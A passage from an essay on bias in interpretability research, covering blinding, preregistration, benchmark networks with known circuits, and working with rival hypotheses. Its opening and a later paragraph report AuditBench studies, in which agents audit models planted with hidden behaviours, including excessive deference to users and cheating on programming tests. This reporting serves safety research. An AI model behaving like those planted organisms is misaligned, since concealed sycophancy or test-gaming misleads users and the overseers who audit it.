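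The summaries helped agents discover some behaviours but made others harder to find. Agents with the summaries discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but discovered a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Overall success fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Another tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model often reported faults it did not have, and success fell to 22.3%.

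Blinding could not have prevented these failures, because the agents had no preferred answer. They followed poor leads and did not look widely enough. Similarly, order affected the search agents mainly by changing what they read.

### Networks with a known mechanism

In an audit, the organisers know what behaviour they planted but not how the network produces it. To test explanations of a mechanism, they need a network whose mechanism they already know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) build one in *Tracr* by translating a short program directly into a network's weights. One program calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". In the resulting network, an MLP layer marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages the marks. After "xacx" the answer is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. An organiser can give analysts the network but withhold the program, then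 check the analysts' explanation against it.

Tracr's networks are unrealistically simple. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own separate space in the activations, whereas trained networks usually pack many features together. Lindner and colleagues tried to make Tracr's networks more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but it appeared to store each number's target position in a different form from the original, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues regard passing a test on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, not as full validation.

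In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks to follow a known circuit instead of writing the weights directly. They apply activation patching to both the network and the program it should follow, and train the network to respond as the program does. They also swap values in parts of the network outside the planned circuit and penalise any effect on the answer. Without this penalty, those parts helped produce the answer, so the planned circuit was not the true mechanism. The collection contains 86 networks, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* drew on it to test agents.

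The weights of these networks look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's do. When the researchers removed the parts that an automatic circuit-finding method had rejected, the accuracy of these networks also changed more like that of ordinary networks than Tracr's did. Because Gupta and colleagues knew the correct circuits, they could show that this method was better than a rival. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits identified by people, had left this unclear.

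But the networks still show signs of how they were made. Their outputs are unusually insensitive to small changes in their parts, which may explain why a method that relies on such changes did badly. Setting parts outside the circuit to zero also affected the outputs, so the answer key may be incomplete, though researchers widely consider this kind of ablation unreliable. The networks are also very small and each performs only one task, so an analyst who can explain one may not be able to explain a circuit in a language model that does thousands of things.

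Larger models with planted behaviours are not necessarily typical either. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed a planted behaviour equally often. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model were on average 2.5 times less interpretable, as measured with one tool, than models trained on it directly.

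Organisers could still run the proposed order test on human researchers and AI agents, using small networks that implement known programs, and score the participants' explanations against those programs.

### What blinding cannot fix

Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the experimenter's bias, not faults in the instrument or method. It also can't supply an explanation that nobody has thought of. The teams studying permutations could have blinded every ablation and still not have thought of cosets. In *AuditBench*, an autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. The agents had no reason to resist this useful clue, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed what the model was doing.

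Hiding data can make such oversights more likely. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare decay of the pion, another short-lived particle. An earlier experiment had set a very low limit on how often the decay could occur, so the team concentrated on reducing background. When another laboratory reported a signal a hundred times larger than that limit, the physicist changed one setting, saw the signal immediately, and concluded that it "could have been seen on the first day".

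Physicists can avoid some of this risk by exploring part of the data openly. The gravitational-wave experiment LIGO used 10% of its data to develop one search and then left that portion out of the final results. Interpretability researchers can easily do the same with text by looking for patterns in one set of passages and testing them blind on another. But this only guards against patterns that are peculiar to the first set of passages. A pattern peculiar to one training run will show up in the new passages too, so researchers would also need to hold out a second training run of the model.

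Klein and Roodman say that none of their blinding methods works when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time, which is close to how a researcher first interprets top-activating examples. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) argues that traditional blinding also fails when data are much more precise than physicists' understanding of the background. Interpretability researchers often understand their background poorly too, as they discovered when autoencoders produced plausible features from random networks.

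Blinding would have helped the biologists who counted 46 chromosomes and put their study aside because they expected 48. They could have chosen which cells were clear enough to count before counting any, so that the count did not influence the choice. But after counting, they could still have blamed their method for the two missing chromosomes.

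## Preregistration and rival hypotheses stated in advance

The biologists who counted 46 chromosomes could blame their method because they had never said what a count other than 48 would mean. Researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses, tests and decision rules before they see the results, which makes a failed prediction harder to explain away. Preregistration helps less when nobody has thought of the right explanation, and older advice about working with several hypotheses at once may help more in that case.

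### What a plan contains

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) report finding only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of natural language processing research. They describe a typical preregistration form, from the website AsPredicted, which covers whether any data already exist, the main hypothesis, what the researchers will measure and how, the conditions they will compare, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding data, and how much data they will collect. The website date-stamps the plan. Researchers may depart from it later, but they should report and explain each change.

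For studies of language models, van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that a preregistration also include the model's settings and the choice of test data. They list questions for researchers to answer before reading through a system's mistakes, such as what kinds of mistake they expect, how they will pick examples, and how many people will judge them. The same questions would also be useful before naming a feature from its top-activating examples.

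A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration in which a journal reviews the plan before the study starts and promises to publish the results whatever they are. Reviewers can then point out a missing rival explanation while there is still time to test it.

### A specimen for a circuit claim

Suppose researchers think that one attention head helps a model complete lists of opposites, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". They have seen the head attend to earlier answers, which fits two explanations. Their plan could read:

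- Explanation A: the head carries the task, "give the opposite", to the end of the prompt.
- Explanation B: the head copies an answer that already appears in the prompt.
- Where they disagree: if the right answer is absent from the examples, ablating the head should lower accuracy under A but not under B. If it is present, both predict a fall.
- Ablation: replace the head's output with its average over unrelated text.
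- Data: 400 new prompts of each kind, which nobody has yet run through the model. If the intact model gets fewer than half of either kind right, the test is void.
- Measure: the fall in accuracy, minus the average fall from ablating each of 20 other heads picked at random.
- Threshold: 10 percentage points. A fall is large if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 10, and small if the whole interval is below 10.

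| Fall when the answer is absent | Fall when the answer is present | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Evidence for A, though the head may also copy |
| Small | Large | Evidence for B |
| Small | Small | No support for either, but other heads may be compensating |
| Large | Small | Neither explanation predicted this, so look for a third |
| Either interval includes 10 | | Undecided |

If the researchers ablated the head by replacing its output with its average over lists of opposites, the replacement would itself carry information about the task, and A could fail the test even if it were true. If they hadn't specified which average to use in advance, they could have picked whichever one suited the explanation they preferred.

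### Arguments for and against

The usual argument for preregistration is that researchers otherwise have too much freedom. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be right almost 100% of the time, while a model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both may publish the first as a success and leave out the second. Hofman and colleagues suggest registering before training a model and again before testing it. They had machine learning researchers use a preregistration template on a practice task, and concluded that several of them might otherwise have produced biased estimates of their models' performance on new data.

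*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Socart and Zeny. Socart points out that many good projects start from curiosity about a model, with no hypothesis to register, and worries that supervisors would steer students towards safe predictions. Zeny replies that exploratory work need not be registered.

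Socart's point about peeking is harder to answer. A researcher can look at all the data, register only the hypothesis that already fits, and present it as a prediction. This would be especially easy in interpretability, where anyone can download GPT-2 small and patch a head within minutes. Zeny's answer is to encourage new test data. Interpretability researchers can easily write new prompts and retrain small models, but few can afford to retrain a large one.

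Søgaard and colleagues also imagine two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one technique to beat its rivals and find that another does better. Ann publishes the result as if she had expected it. Bob keeps adding datasets until he has a collection on which his favourite wins. Ann misleads readers about what she predicted, but only Bob protects his original hypothesis. A preregistered plan naming the datasets would have revealed Bob's additions, and Ann could have labelled her finding exploratory.

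Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, doubts that readers need to know a study's original plan. If a researcher registers one test and then uses another, Rubin argues, readers should ask whether the second test is good, which they can judge without knowing about the first. He thinks researchers should instead explain their reasoning, publish their data, materials and code, and show whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses.

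Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings on one behaviour of GPT-2 small, and the results support the last of these suggestions. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements about the circuit's size and main location 73.2% of the time. Fixing the score used to judge the circuits, the most influential single choice, only reduced this to 59.4%. Registration stops a team from choosing its settings to get the answer it wants, but it doesn't ensure that the settings are right. With this much variation, two honest teams could register different plans, follow them exactly and contradict each other.

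Rubin's argument is about what readers need, but anchoring is a problem for the researcher. Public code lets other people run tests the original team avoided, but it does not show what result would have changed the team's mind. Rubin accepts that careful planning can improve research, but notes that researchers can plan without registering. For anchoring, the useful step is probably deciding in advance what would count against a favoured explanation. Registration adds a date stamp, which makes it harder to revise that decision quietly.

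Preregistration only helps if someone compares the paper with the plan. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), by Aline Claesen and colleagues, made this comparison for 27 preregistered studies published in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two studies followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. These were early attempts at preregistration, and a deviation can be an improvement, but readers of most of these papers could not have told from the text alone how far the study had departed from its plan. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for interpretability research.

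### Interpretability studies that fixed their rules first

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) contains the clearest case of a registered prediction failing. Holonomy measures twisting. A pair of axes carried around a tiny loop in a twisted space comes back slightly rotated, and the holonomy is that rotation divided by the loop's area. Richards predicted that in Google's Gemma 2 2B, loops would show more twisting in planes defined by two active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. The rationale was that if meaning is concentrated along active features, the geometry might reflect it.

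Richards decided beforehand that only an increase of at least 25% would matter, and set out four possible verdicts. The prediction would be corroborated if the confidence interval was entirely above 25%, falsified if entirely below, inconclusive if the interval included 25%, and undefined if the comparison could not be made fairly. Richards changed the plan once, before the main measurements, because the sample size had been based on data from the wrong point in the network.

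Across 390 text passages, the planes with two active features showed about a quarter less twisting (95% interval 14% to 36%). Without the registered prediction, Richards could easily have presented this as evidence that meaning smooths the geometry. Under the rules, Richards also could not rank random planes against the other two kinds, because too few of them were comparable in size.

The rules were less useful for interpreting the reversal, because "falsified" covered everything from no difference to a large difference in the wrong direction. The interval includes a fall of 20%, which is the threshold applied in reverse, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its importance. Richards leaves the cause open. A planned test suggested that size did not explain the differences, but the design always chose strongly active pairs of features, so it could not separate their meaning from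 the strength of their activation. A check after the main analysis also found that distortion of the axes on their way round the loop was associated with about 40% of the variation in the difference.

Numerical thresholds are less of a safeguard if researchers can change what they measure. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds before analysing a small network that tracks nested brackets. An explanation had to match the network's outputs and its weights, and had to predict the effects of patching and of ablating each part, each with a correlation above 0.99. The planned prediction method failed, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects, apart from small calculation errors, so the new correlations were above 0.9995. McCann also replaced the planned hand-written explanation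 with one built from the network's own weights, which matched by definition.

This left the outputs as the only real test within a single network, and the explanation missed that threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann is open about all of this. The thresholds did prove useful when McCann compared different training runs, where the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. Under a looser standard, McCann might have counted 0.69 as a success, but missing the threshold led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks can hold the same features in coordinates rotated relative to one another.

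Kadu and colleagues preregistered a replication of their own finding that changing one head in a GPT-2 small circuit barely altered the next head's effect. They used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, and the change in effect was within both of their limits for all eight templates. One limit was easy to meet because they had set it at more than ten times the change they had already seen.

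Their plan also included a comparison with control heads, which had no known role in the circuit. The typical change was about 50 times larger in the published circuit than in the control heads. But most of the changes in the control heads were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error, and the plan required a clear measurement in both groups. Kadu and colleagues therefore made no claim about the comparison and treated the whole result as exploratory. They also reported that two other registered hypotheses had failed.

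Mahale wrote two abstracts before the main analysis, one for each possible outcome, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. Mahale also kept a dated log of every change. One registered prediction was that circuits would differ more in how they were described than in which prompts they got right. This held overall but failed at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported both findings because the registered figure alone would have been misleading. Following a plan exactly can make a paper worse if the plan commits the researcher to a poor summary of the data.

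### Several explanations instead of one

A researcher can preregister a single favourite hypothesis and remain as attached to it as before. Registration could even strengthen the attachment, since Heuer observed that analysts have an interest in maintaining an assessment once they have put it in writing.

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), Thomas Chamberlin compared scientists' attachment to their own explanation to a parent's affection for a child. They look for facts that fit the explanation and are slow to see those that don't. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation from the start, so that the scientist becomes the parent of a whole family and can't favour one child. This also makes it easier to notice when several causes act together. Chamberlin thought that rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust might all have helped form the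 basins of the Great Lakes, in which case geologists should ask how much each contributed.

John Platt, a biophysicist, turned the idea into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964):

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out one or more of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Divide what remains into finer hypotheses and repeat.

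Platt recommended asking which hypothesis each experiment could disprove, and which experiment could disprove each hypothesis. He credited this habit with the rapid progress of molecular biology. His evidence was a set of examples from successful fields, which doesn't show that the habit caused their success.

The example plan follows Platt, but its table allows for Chamberlin's point that two explanations can both be partly right. The dispute over permutations ended that way, and an experiment designed to eliminate one account would have missed how the two fit together.

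Psychology experiments give mixed support for working with rival hypotheses. People did better on Wason's number puzzle when they had to find two rules, but science students whom Garavan and colleagues trained to hold several hypotheses and try to disprove them did worse than untrained students. The two-rule puzzle gave people a definite second thing to look for, whereas the students had to invent their own alternatives in an unfamiliar setting. Rival hypotheses may therefore help most once researchers have seen enough to make them specific.

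### Exploring first, then testing

Neel Nanda advises people entering interpretability to explore without a plan at first, trying whatever gives the most information for the time spent. He thinks believing something false for a while does little harm if they keep trying to disprove it. Once they have a definite hypothesis, they should treat every result as false until it has survived serious attempts to refute it. Nanda suggests specific exercises, such as spending five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be wrong or asking a colleague for other explanations, because he thinks telling yourself to be more sceptical achieves little.

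Exploring first and then preregistering a replication fits the way interpretability researchers work better than preregistering everything would. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken suggest this approach where new data are available, and Kadu and colleagues used it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote Gelman and Loken as saying that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses before looking at the data.

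Nanda also advises researchers who are exploring to reserve most of their confidence for an explanation they haven't thought of yet. Platt's procedure can easily lead researchers to overlook this possibility. Suppose a researcher gives explanation A a 30% chance, B 20%, and everything else 50%. If an experiment then rules out B with a result that was equally likely under all the other explanations, the probability of A rises only to 30 ÷ 80, or about 38%, whereas someone who had considered only A and B would now be certain of A.

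Exploring first may fix how a researcher groups the parts of a network, as early views of a blurred picture may fix how a viewer groups its parts. Even severe tests of each hypothesis could then leave the grouping itself untested. A colleague who has not seen the early results could write the list of rival hypotheses before reading the favoured explanation, but nobody appears to have tested whether this would help.

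### Stating assumptions and reviewing in public

Two proposals from 2026 would change what the whole field expects of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors who claim to have found the cause of a behaviour to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to justify it.
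3. List the assumptions it depends on in a numbered section.
4. Test each main assumption, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

Researchers who patch a part of a network usually assume that the patch doesn't activate some other pathway that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu point out that an influential 2023 paper on a GPT-2 small circuit did not state this assumption, and that other researchers showed a year later how such patches can mislead. Writing down an assumption also makes it easier to find a rival explanation, because someone can then test whether the assumption is false. If the first team to study the permutation network had listed "the hidden layer multiplies matrices" as an assumption, it would have been easier to see that the evidence for it was missing.

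Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on assumptions in ten papers, not chosen at random, and found none, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with standard phrases, and want reviewers to look for real tests. For that reason, the fourth requirement is the most valuable, and it is close to what a preregistration would contain.

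Lan and colleagues propose a public website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results, before or after a paper appears. Much of this information already exists, scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Users would debate guidelines and revise them as evidence came in. The site would also record which claims depend on which others, and warn everyone following a claim if an assumption behind it turned out to be false.

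Such warnings could have reached people who still used causal tracing to choose layers for editing, or who cited induction heads without mentioning the later findings. Preregistration can't do this, because it constrains the team that makes a claim, not the people who later rely on it. But a site full of partial results would show more people weak evidence early. If early evidence does anchor researchers, the site could anchor more of them, unless each post also listed the explanations its evidence could not rule out.

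The larger obstacle is getting people to do the work, because checking somebody else's experiment brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope public records of each person's reviews and replications would count towards a career, but they had no active users when they made the proposal. The website would be useful only if many researchers kept it up to date, whereas a single team can write a plan like the specimen in an afternoon.
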